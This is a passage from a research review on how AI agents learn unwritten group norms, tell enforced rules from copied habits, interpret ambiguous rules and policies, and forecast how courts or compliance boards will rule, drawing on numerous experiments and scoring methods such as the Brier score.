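Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best overall. Its messages followed the rule about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model. It succeeded 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano, and 63% with the larger Gemma 4 31B. If its first step produces a wrong description, the second step applies that description anyway.

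More elaborate reasoning about other minds brought little benefit. In a smaller test on six rules with Qwen3 8B, agents using the Theory of Mind module complied 20.0% of the time. When the module also estimated what the others believed about the newcomer, compliance rose to 21.1%, and each update took seven model calls instead of five.

The modules did best on rules that required one small addition, such as a symbol or fixed phrase, which they followed 61% of the time. This fell to 42% when a word had to appear at least a certain number of times, and to 17% when it had to appear an exact number of times. Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with norms, since a module may have the correct rule, such as that "true" must occur exactly twice, and still miscount while rewriting. Giving the modules the correct rule, as the café study did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would show how many failures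 were of this kind.

Results on individual rules were also erratic. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time under an otherwise identical rule. Wynn and colleagues suggest the difference may come from how the model breaks words into pieces, or from the data it happened to receive during the run. An average over many rules is therefore much more informative than a success or failure on one.

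### Copying habits along with rules

A newcomer can comply by copying everything the group does, even if it can't tell which behaviours matter. To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, if the rule required a lightning-bolt symbol, members might also use a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The researchers then counted how often the newcomer copied any of these habits.

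Modules that followed the rule better also copied more habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied the habits somewhat less but still failed to separate the rule from them. In the lightning-bolt case, the Theory of Mind module concluded that every response must contain all four items and invented purposes for them, such as using stars for secondary points in lists.

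The evidence against Direct Edit is weak because it is instructed to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and copying the habits is a correct reading of that instruction. The other designs provide better evidence because they are asked for the criterion the group enforces, and two are asked what separates accepted messages from rejected ones.

Copying can also be sensible when it carries no penalty. A newcomer that sees four possible requirements and copies them all is certain to include the right one, while choosing one at random would succeed a quarter of the time. But because its messages always get replies, it never learns which items it could omit. Leaving out one item at a time would identify the real requirement in at most three messages, with at most one of them unanswered.

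Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the standard experiment on over-imitation in children. A child watches someone obtain a reward through a series of actions, one of which is unnecessary, and most children copy the unnecessary action too. When a puppet takes a turn and skips that action, children often object without prompting, which suggests they see it as a norm.

Evans et al. (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a pointless action in front of children aged four to six. The children tended to copy the majority, but not when the majority's method included the pointless action.

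People in general may be less selective than these children. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites research reporting that over-imitation increases with age and that adults copy pointless actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and described this as consistent with indiscriminate copying. A model's rate of copying is therefore not enough to distinguish it from a person. A more revealing test would be whether the model objects when another newcomer leaves out the star, as the children did with the puppet.

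### Making the habits expensive

A learner that knows which behaviours matter should drop the others when they get in the way. Wynn and colleagues tested this by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet. Copying a habit could therefore use up the space needed for the answer and the real rule. The instructions for both the newcomer and its module included the word limit.

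Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply with almost every module and model. Even with Gemma 4 31B, which ran the modules best, both fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the models kept copying indiscriminately and ran out of room.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment changed the habits themselves as well as how much space they took up. A sonnet is far more conspicuous than a star and could have distracted the module from the real rule even with unlimited space. Keeping the sonnets and varying only the word limit would show how much of the drop came from the lost space. The copying rate under each limit would also be more direct evidence than the fall in accuracy.

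### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The café study, *NormGym*, reached a more favourable conclusion about imitation. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules on which the model had succeeded in every test, this time giving all the other agents an unpunished habit, either always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules. According to the paper's main text, the model never mistook the habit for the rule.

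Results in the appendix complicate that claim. The model did worse on the two rules that forbade a door. When the bottom door was off limits, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. It inferred a false rule from the habit of pausing, rather than stating the habit itself as the rule. This is close to what happened in the debates.

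The two experiments also differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Feature | Café test with habits | Debate with habits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with a module that could run on a larger model |
| Sanction | A red cross on the offender at that step | "No response." to a whole message |
| Hint that a rule may exist | Yes | Not for the newcomer, but most modules had one |
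| Who has the habit | Every other agent | Individual members |
| Choice of rules | Eight that the model had already solved | Taken from the general list |
| What counts against the model | An unfinished errand or a violation | Any copied habit |

The scoring alone could explain much of the disagreement. A newcomer in the café could copy the pauses and still get full marks if it finished its errand within 100 steps. It had little chance to copy the door habit, because the errands in those tests named the door to use. The café test therefore shows that habits usually didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol from following the rule, but not how often the model copied them.

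Choosing rules that the model had already solved also favours it, because these rules probably have the clearest evidence, and a habit is more likely to mislead a learner that is still undecided. However, some of the decline on the two door rules may be due to chance. A model that follows a rule 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six tests, so some of the eight rules may not have been fully solved in the first place.

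Model size may also matter. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in group chats where scripted members follow a hidden norm and sanction breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted significantly more than the open-weight models, but this does not show that they copied more selectively. In the debates, the modules that followed the rule best also copied the most habits, so better models could increase such copying before they reduce it.

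The form of the sanction probably matters too, because a learner that can't tell what it did wrong has more reason to copy everything. A red cross marks one move by one agent, and only a few features of that move could be at fault, whereas "No response." rejects a message of up to 200 words, in which the fault could be a missing symbol, the length, the opening or the argument.

### The effect of a hint

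A third experiment suggests that a hint can make a large difference. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models by having them write the next message in 38 invented group chats. Each chat had its own hidden norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions in one word or responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. Two or three of the roughly 27 messages in each chat demonstrated the norm, and nobody punished a breach. The researchers chose cases in which a typical assistant's reply would break the norm.

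With no special instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. With a hint in the prompt that a repeated local pattern or norm might be present, their scores rose to 81.6% and 84.2%. Both models could often find the norm, but they often needed the hint before they treated the earlier messages as a guide to their own conduct. The same hint raised GPT-5.5's score only from 34.2% to 36.8%, and it lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's score.

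The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 38 chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge. Its verdicts matched a human auditor's labels on 85 of 100 sampled messages, and Gemini was stricter than the auditor. The main pattern was the same with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

Models in the café learned almost nothing from watching others comply, yet two models in the chats made good use of compliant examples, which were the only evidence they had. The café models may therefore have struggled partly because they had to follow many moving figures through pictures and coordinates, rather than because they learn poorly from others. But the chats had no competing habits to ignore, and a model could pass by imitating the style of earlier replies. Winiarek and colleagues do not test whether a model knows which features of those replies the group would insist on.

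### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

Nobody appears to have repeated either main study or run it on newer models. The most useful next step would be to run one strong model and one small model through the same debate, with and without a hint that a rule exists, and with the group responding to faults either by silence or by a message naming the fault. If the strong model copied few habits even when the group was silent and gave no hint, model size would be the main explanation. If both models became selective once the group named the fault, vague sanctions would be the main problem. If neither model became selective even then, the case for a general weakness in telling rules from habits would be much stronger.

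Researchers should change the café test to report every agent's penalties in text, to see whether models still learn mainly from their own. They should also add habits to randomly chosen rules, including rules the model finds difficult, and count how often the model copies those habits.

The researchers could also test what the model believes, instead of guessing, by offering the newcomer a small reward after the learning period for dropping one behaviour of its choice. A newcomer that had learned that the star was only a habit would drop it and keep the lightning bolt, while one that had only copied the group would have no reason to drop one rather than the other.

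## Reading rules whose wording does not settle the case

An agent doesn't have to infer a written rule from conduct, but the rule's wording may still not settle the case. If the agent misreads the rule, it will base its prediction of the ruling on that misreading.

### Four ways a rule can be unclear

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent meets these problems in the purchasing code:

- An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings. The agent has ten days to reject a faulty delivery, and "days" could mean calendar days or working days.
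- A vague standard has no sharp boundary. The agent must give suppliers "reasonable" notice before cancelling an order. An hour is too little and three months is plenty, but two weeks is arguable.
- A gap is a case that no clause covers. The code has rules for buying from manufacturers and wholesalers, and a supplier offers its stock in an online auction.
- A conflict arises when the agent cannot obey two rules at once. It must take the cheapest safe offer, but it may not buy more than 40% of any product from one supplier, and the cheapest offer comes from a supplier that has already reached 40%.

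Context often settles an ambiguous word. If the code uses "working days" elsewhere, plain "days" probably means calendar days. Context won't supply an exact threshold for a vague word like "reasonable", so the agent has to compare the case with what people usually accept. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models' judgments of carelessness, like people's, were influenced more by information about what others do than by information about economic costs. When no rule covers the case, the agent has to consider what the drafters would have written, or whether silence means permission. When two rules conflict, it needs a way to rank them, such as preferring the more specific one.

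### Several readings with weights

A good reader lists the defensible readings of a rule and gives each a weight. In the example of the 500 free garments and the rule against accepting "gifts", each weight is an invented probability that the retailer's compliance board would adopt that reading.

| Meaning of "gift" | Weight | Can the agent accept the garments? |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit to the buyer personally | 60% | Yes |
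| Anything a supplier provides free | 25% | No |
| Anything of value left off the order | 15% | Only if the order lists them |

There is a 40% chance that the board would forbid the offer as the supplier made it. Listing the garments on the order reduces that chance to 25% and takes almost no effort. An agent that kept only the most likely reading of the rule would see no reason to list them.

An agent that treats one reading as certain also can't use later evidence to correct it. Suppose the agent finds an old ruling in which the board made a buyer return free samples, and this ruling is four times as likely under either of the stricter readings as under the first. The probability that the garments are forbidden then rises from 40% to 73% (odds of 0.4/0.6 to 1.6/0.6). If the agent had treated the first reading as certain, the probability would have stayed at zero.

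Even a weight of 50% can describe two different situations. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, have each reader judge whether a rule allows a case, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). If x̄ is the average judgment, their measure of disagreement is

4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) over the readers + 4 × the variance of x.

The total is 1 both when four readers all answer 0.5 and when two answer 0 and two answer 1. In the first example, the whole total comes from the first term because every reader is unsure, so the agent should look for more facts about the case. In the second, it comes from the second term because each reader is sure but they disagree. More facts may not help there, and the agent should find out which answer the board favors.

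Models tend to settle on one reading. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that when people ask about ambiguous personal situations, such as a puzzling text message, models overwhelmingly resolve the ambiguity. Asking several models may not reveal the alternatives either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation was silent, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models graded in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority reading. Three examiners are too few to show how common each reading is among lawyers, but a poll of the models would have made the minority's defensible reading look like an error.

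### Whether rewording the question changes the answer

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking how ordinary speakers of English would understand it, and some have asked a chatbot that question. Judge Kevin Newsom did so in a case about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this practice assumes the question has one correct answer.

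*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer such questions consistently. It gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the claim was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. With the simplest wording, six models each gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes.

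GPT-4, the strongest model, did better than those totals suggest. Its answers to at least seven of the nine wordings agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings would also confuse people, such as the one asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. The instability still lets anyone who wants a particular answer reword the question until they get it.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using about 30 human judgments per dispute. GPT-4 came closest, with probabilities that explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. With a cut-off chosen in hindsight, those probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of GPT-4's worst errors involved a sculptor whose bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from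 an internal source. GPT-4 gave a high probability that the claim was covered, but only 17% of people thought it was.

These models are now old, and most had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's argument that training on huge amounts of ordinary writing would make models good judges of ordinary meaning. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers stayed fairly consistent across rewordings of a question but still didn't match human judgments well. That consistency makes errors harder to catch, because asking again in different words no longer exposes them.

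*Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview by some of the same researchers, suggests asking models for arguments on both sides instead of a verdict. That would suit a purchasing agent, which needs the competing readings anyway.

Eric Martínez draws a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. He found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, he argues that models predict how people understand a text about as well as judges who rely on dictionaries and canons (traditional rules of thumb for interpretation). Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors. Both points can be true, because a model that is right 78% of the time can help an agent a great deal if its confidence is low in the cases it gets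 wrong, but much less if it is equally confident in all of them.

Models can also be biased when they apply vague standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied less, and they seemed to favour governments and corporations. They differed systematically from people's answers on 19 questions, but extremely on only four. A shop's agent with the same bias could favour the retailer when deciding what counts as a "reasonable" time for a refund, and could also overestimate how many people would agree.

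### How agents apply an unclear policy

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to act on their own readings of a rule. They looked for unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as the requirement that items be in "unused" condition, and wrote 40 return requests whose outcomes depended on those clauses. They paired each request with ten simulated customers, which gave 400 scenarios. Four models played the customer service agent, and each scenario could end in one of seven outcomes, including a full refund, a refusal and a transfer to a human.

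All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Individual models also varied when they repeated a scenario. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, with two runs agreeing 69.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B the least, at 28.6%.

Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that the models interpret the policy differently, but the 4.2% rate of four-way agreement is weak evidence for this. If every model chose at random among the same three outcomes, any two would agree 33% of the time, but all four would agree only 3.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from individual models varying between runs. The simulated customers also improvised their side of the conversation, so the models may not have received the same facts.

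Disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake here, since human annotators also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible. It is more worrying that agents told to be direct refused refunds more often than agents told to be very helpful, because neither instruction has any bearing on what "unused" means. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases and found that they sometimes changed the winning party even when the prompt was identical.

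### Making readings more consistent

Rules written for AI models are often unclear too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

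Some of this disagreement may be model error. If a rule were clear but each of the five models independently made a mistake in 13% of cases, at least one would dissent in half of cases, because 1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50. For error alone to produce 85% disagreement, each model would have to be wrong in nearly a third of cases, so the wording probably causes much of the disagreement over the worst rules.

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of models that find a reply compliant, the entropy is

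−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

One remedy was to give all the models the same instruction on how to interpret rules. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions based on legal practice, including one to read a rule narrowly and one to read it broadly. On the five most disputed rules, average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

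The other remedy was to have a model revise the rules. The researchers did this for five rules, until a single judge model gave much the same verdicts under all 12 instructions. For example, a rule that a response "must discourage and oppose torture" and similar cruelties became a rule that it "must not promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning. But a pancake recipe complies with the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. The revision made the rule clearer partly by making it less demanding. A retailer's purchasing agent can suggest a change like this to the retailer's code, but the decision is the retailer's.

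Consistent readings can still be wrong, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method doesn't guarantee what the rule-maker intended.

Even without a remedy, an agent can benefit from knowing which clauses are likely to cause trouble. Dong and colleagues cite research by Hall and Paschal (2026), who had a language model score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The scores predicted moderately well which contracts would end in dispute. A purchasing agent could use similar scores to decide when to ask for clearer terms before it signs.

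### Whose reading counts

Researchers disagree about what a reader should look for. One option is the meaning an ordinary reader would take from the text, which lets people follow a rule without knowing its history. Another is the drafters' purpose, which helps most when they did not foresee the case. The third is the reading that the body with authority over the rule would adopt.

The three approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose a survey finds that most people would call the 500 garments a gift, because they are free. An agent that follows the ordinary meaning declines them. Also suppose the minutes of the committee that wrote the code show that it wanted to stop suppliers from buying holidays for the retailer's staff. An agent that follows the code's purpose accepts the garments, since they go to the company. Finally, suppose the board's recent rulings allow free goods if the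 order lists them. An agent that follows the board's reading has the garments added to the order and then accepts them.

Only the board's reading determines whether the agent will face a penalty, so only under the third target is reading the rule part of predicting penalties. The other two readings then serve as evidence of how the board will read the rule. The survey is valuable if the board usually follows ordinary usage, but the minutes matter more if it usually looks at the history of the code. When the board has never ruled on anything similar, the survey and the minutes may be the best evidence available.

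The board can't use the third target, because it can't decide what "gift" means by predicting its own decision. It needs reasons based on the text or its purpose. Research on ordinary meaning therefore matters to judges even where an agent can't use it to predict how a court will rule. Purushothama and colleagues also note that ordinary speakers' understanding may differ from how a judge would resolve the dispute.

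Most studies that compare models with people use the first target, but *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses the second. It tests whether lawyers and models can recover the term that the parties to a contract would have written. In the area of law it covers, recovering that term is the agreed goal, so there is a correct answer to score against.

For the third target, *Judge AI* (2026) examines models in the role of judge, and *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a US federal appeals court in eight cases. The model disagreed with the court half the time about whether the text was ambiguous, which is no better than a coin toss would do on average. However, eight cases and an old model are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison also covered only whether the wording was ambiguous, so a model could agree with the court on that and still choose a different meaning.

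## Predicting how an authoritative body will classify conduct

Once an agent has listed the defensible readings of a rule, it has to estimate which one the authoritative body would adopt. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. He advised his readers to look at it as a bad man would, who cares nothing for principle and only wants to know what will happen to him.

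Hart and others objected that judges can't take this view of their own work, just as the compliance board can't settle what "gift" means by predicting its own decision. Holmes's definition also implies that the highest court can't get the law wrong, yet lawyers often criticise its rulings as mistakes.

This is a good argument against the definition, but people outside the court still need the prediction. The retailer's purchasing agent is not on the compliance board. Even if it thinks the board's reading of "gift" is mistaken, it needs to know that the board will apply that reading. The agent should also keep its own reading, because if the two differ, the retailer may want to appeal or ask for clearer wording.

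### Classification, detection and penalty

The chance that the board would forbid an act differs from the chance that the act will lead to a penalty. The board will penalise the retailer's agent for accepting the 500 free garments only if the case reaches the board, the board classifies the purchase as forbidden, and it chooses a penalty instead of a warning. Suppose one such purchase in ten reaches the board, the chance of a "forbidden" ruling is 40%, and the board penalises three violations in four. The chance of a penalty is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 3%.

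If the agent reports a "3% risk", its manager may conclude that the purchase is almost certainly allowed, even though it has a 40% chance of breaking the code. The 3% figure is useful for deciding how much money to set aside for penalties, but an agent that intends to follow the rules even when nobody checks needs the 40% figure.

The multiplication is valid only if the board would forbid the purchases it hears about as often as the ones it doesn't. That is doubtful, because colleagues are more likely to report a purchase that looks wrong. Some sanctions also don't require a ruling, such as when manufacturers stop answering.

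### How to score a forecast

Accuracy, the obvious measure, is the share of cases in which the forecaster predicted the right outcome. It can be high even if the forecaster knows nothing about individual cases. If a court finds a violation in 70% of its cases, a forecaster that always answers "violation" will be right 70% of the time.

The Brier score also takes stated confidence into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of a violation and y is 1 if the court finds one and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always states 0.7 scores

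0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A model has to beat both 70% and 0.21 to show that it can tell one case from another, and it can beat one without the other.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always states 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Always states 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Right in 75% of cases, always states 100% or 0% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Right in 75% of cases, always states 75% or 25% | 75% | 0.19 |

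The last two forecasters make the same mistakes, but only the less confident one beats the base rate on both measures. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes the Brier score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

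Models do show this kind of overconfidence. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models on forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by always giving the base rate. A standard statistical correction to its probabilities lowered the score to 0.148, which shows that its answers contained useful information but were far too confident.

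Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell you how one case differs from another.

The base rate should also come from cases like the one being predicted. Suppose the retailer's buyers accept 1,000 free offers a year, of which 100 break the code. Colleagues report 35 of those and 15 of the harmless ones. The board hears these 50 cases and finds violations in 35, or 70%. An agent that applied this figure to an ordinary offer would greatly overestimate the chance of a violation, because only 10% of all the accepted offers were violations. Court cases are also a selected sample. In an economic model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, the two sides usually settle a dispute when they agree about who would win, so the outcomes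 of disputes that go to trial are unusually uncertain.

### Leakage

Past cases are a valid test of forecasting only if the forecaster can't see the outcome. Leakage occurs when the input includes information from after the supposed forecast date. Court judgments are a common source of leakage. A court writes its account of the facts once it knows how it will rule, and may stress the facts that support the ruling. A program that reads this account is therefore partly detecting a decision the court has already made.

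Later information can also leak into a language model's forecast from its training data, which may include reports of the ruling, and from web searches. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasoning into individual claims, dated each one and estimated how much it had moved the forecast. One set of questions had answers that became known only after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have remembered them. When the models used a search tool restricted to earlier dates, later information still made up 17% to 19% of the reasoning that drove their forecasts on these questions. Date restrictions can let later information through because web pages often carry the wrong date or change after they are dated.

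The same study included 100 US Supreme Court cases. One model's Brier scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.187 under four methods, and screening out leaked claims made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that legal forecasts depend little on leakage because the relevant precedents are mostly old. But their method examines only the reasons a model writes down, so it would not detect a model that remembered the ruling and justified it entirely from old precedents.

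*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on yes-or-no questions from 110 decided Supreme Court cases. Given only the facts and the question, the models agreed with the Court 91% of the time on average. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. Good forecasters get about 80% on undecided cases, so the models were probably remembering many of the outcomes.

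The safest test uses undecided cases. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with language models at predicting pending cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, after all four models were released. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance.

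### From early court forecasts to ordinary lawsuits

The information given to a program that predicts court decisions matters as much as its accuracy, as two early results reviewed in *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte et al., 2025) show. One program predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 75% accuracy, using the text of the court's own judgments. Another correctly predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court, but it used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which aren't available before the decision.

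For years, people were better at this than programs. The founder of FantasySCOTUS, a league for predicting Supreme Court cases, recalled on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that its best players got up to 85% right, while an algorithm he helped build reached about 70% around 2016. Luck explains some of the best players' record, so the crowd is a fairer comparison. Legal Futures' *Crowdsourcing “can accurately predict court decisions 80% of time” says study* reports that the best method of combining players' predictions was right 80.8% of the time. Always guessing that the Court will reverse the lower court would be right nearly 62% of the time.

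In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material. The model correctly predicted 82% of cases and 74% of individual votes for the term that began in October 2024. The Court hears arguments in only about 60 cases a term, so the margin of error on the 82% is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to show that the model is better than a good crowd of forecasters.

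Most disputes never reach a supreme court. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 ordinary civil cases from 12 American states. After each new filing, their system estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. To keep later information from leaking into these estimates, they removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, and compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They tested the system on the most recent fifth of the cases.

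A language model read every document, answered a fixed list of questions about it and wrote a short summary. The system then found the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar earlier cases and calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. A statistical model combined these win rates with other information, such as the area of law and the type of party. The outcomes of similar cases were the most useful input. The identities of the judge and the law firms added little to the other inputs, although the filings may already reflect their influence.

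The system was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received such a prediction, so its accuracy on the rest was about 59%. For an agent, knowing whether its case is in the high-probability group matters more than knowing the 61% average.

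Extra information mostly helped with cases that were already fairly clear. Among cases of similar length, the forecasts did not become more certain as more documents arrived. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law was unsettled in the hard cases or the record lacked the decisive evidence.

These figures describe how lawsuits end, which is not quite the same as how courts classify conduct. When the parties settle, the court never rules on whether the conduct was lawful. A case recorded as a "loss" may have been dismissed on procedural grounds, or settled privately and entered only as a dismissal. The system's accuracy also fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained it on some states and tested it on others. The drop would probably be larger for an agent doing business in a new country.

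### Predicting individual judges

Before a hearing, lawyers often read the judge's earlier opinions to learn how the judge thinks. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can use the same method. The models answered 14 questions about each earlier opinion, such as whether it put the text of the law above its purpose, or strict rules above practical consequences. Zheng and colleagues averaged the answers to build a profile of each justice. A model then received the facts of a new case, the legal question and a justice's profile with no name attached, and had to predict how that justice would answer the question.

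For each of the 110 cases, the models predicted the answers of two justices, the one who wrote the Court's opinion and the one who wrote the dissent. The two had given opposite answers, so a model without profiles, which receives the same input for both, gets one right and one wrong and scores 50%. With profiles, the ten models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71.2%.

Within that average, the models were right about 83% of the justices who wrote Court opinions but only 41% of the dissenters, which is worse than tossing a coin. Without profiles they had been right about only 9% of the dissenters, so the profiles helped a lot, but memorised outcomes still seem to have biased the models towards the winning side. Profiles might therefore work better on undecided cases. However, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model might recognise a justice from the profile and use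 what else it knows about that person.

One of the 14 questions, on limited or active government, was close to party politics. Leaving it out reduced the average gain only from about 12 percentage points to 10, so the profiles contained information beyond a justice's political side.

### Why better legal reasoning can make worse predictions

An agent could also forecast a ruling by deciding the case itself and assuming that the board will agree, but this works only if the board decides for the same reasons. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, shows how far their reasons can diverge.

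Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had each decided the same simulated appeal, brought by a military commander against his conviction for aiding war crimes. In some versions, the commander was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, while in others he mocked the tribunal. These differences had no legal bearing on the appeal. The precedent in the file also varied, supporting the conviction in half the versions and its reversal in the others. Posner and Saran gave the materials to GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four combinations.

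GPT-4o followed the precedent much more closely than the judges did, and the commander's character did not significantly affect its decisions. The gap was widest when the precedent supported the conviction but the commander was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 40% of the judges did. With the same precedent and an unsympathetic commander, every judge upheld the conviction.

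Asking GPT-4o for a prediction instead of a decision didn't help. Posner and Saran asked it to estimate how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 18 (72%) in three of the combinations and 17 in the fourth. It answered 18 both for the combination where 40% of the judges had upheld the conviction and for the one where all of them had. GPT-4o was in effect giving a base rate, possibly because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold the decision below.

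Telling GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy didn't make it more lenient towards the sympathetic commander either. Its explanations often mentioned the reconciliation work, then dismissed it as irrelevant.

Part of the reason may be that models learn about judges from their written opinions. None of the judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions, so a model trained on such explanations will learn how judges use precedents and statutes but miss other influences. More training on opinions could make it better at legal argument without teaching it what influenced the judges.

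Better reasoning can lower a model's score at predicting rulings. Suppose the board decides 100 cases and, in 30 of them, departs from the best reading of its code because it makes a common mistake. A model that always finds the best reading predicts 70 rulings correctly. A weaker model that makes the board's mistake in 20 of those 30 cases and misreads the code in 10 of the other 70 predicts 80 correctly (20 + 60).

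The evidence that real judges differ from models in this way is weak. With 31 judges and four combinations, each percentage rests on about eight people. The judges had an hour for a complicated case, and they upheld the conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal, which suggests that chance played a large part. GPT-4o is an old model, and it read the longest documents as summaries, which may have left out the signs of remorse.

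Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of the repeats the results were closer to those of law students, who had also followed precedent, than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents, was nearly three times as far from the judges as GPT-4o had been, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily predict judges' decisions better.

Some of what judges do may be impossible to forecast. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that, in a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. If judges given identical papers split 60 to 40 and nothing about them reveals how each will rule, the best possible forecast is right 60% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.24. An agent that claims more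 than 60% confidence in such a forecast is overconfident, however well it knows the law.

### Informal judgments of what is appropriate

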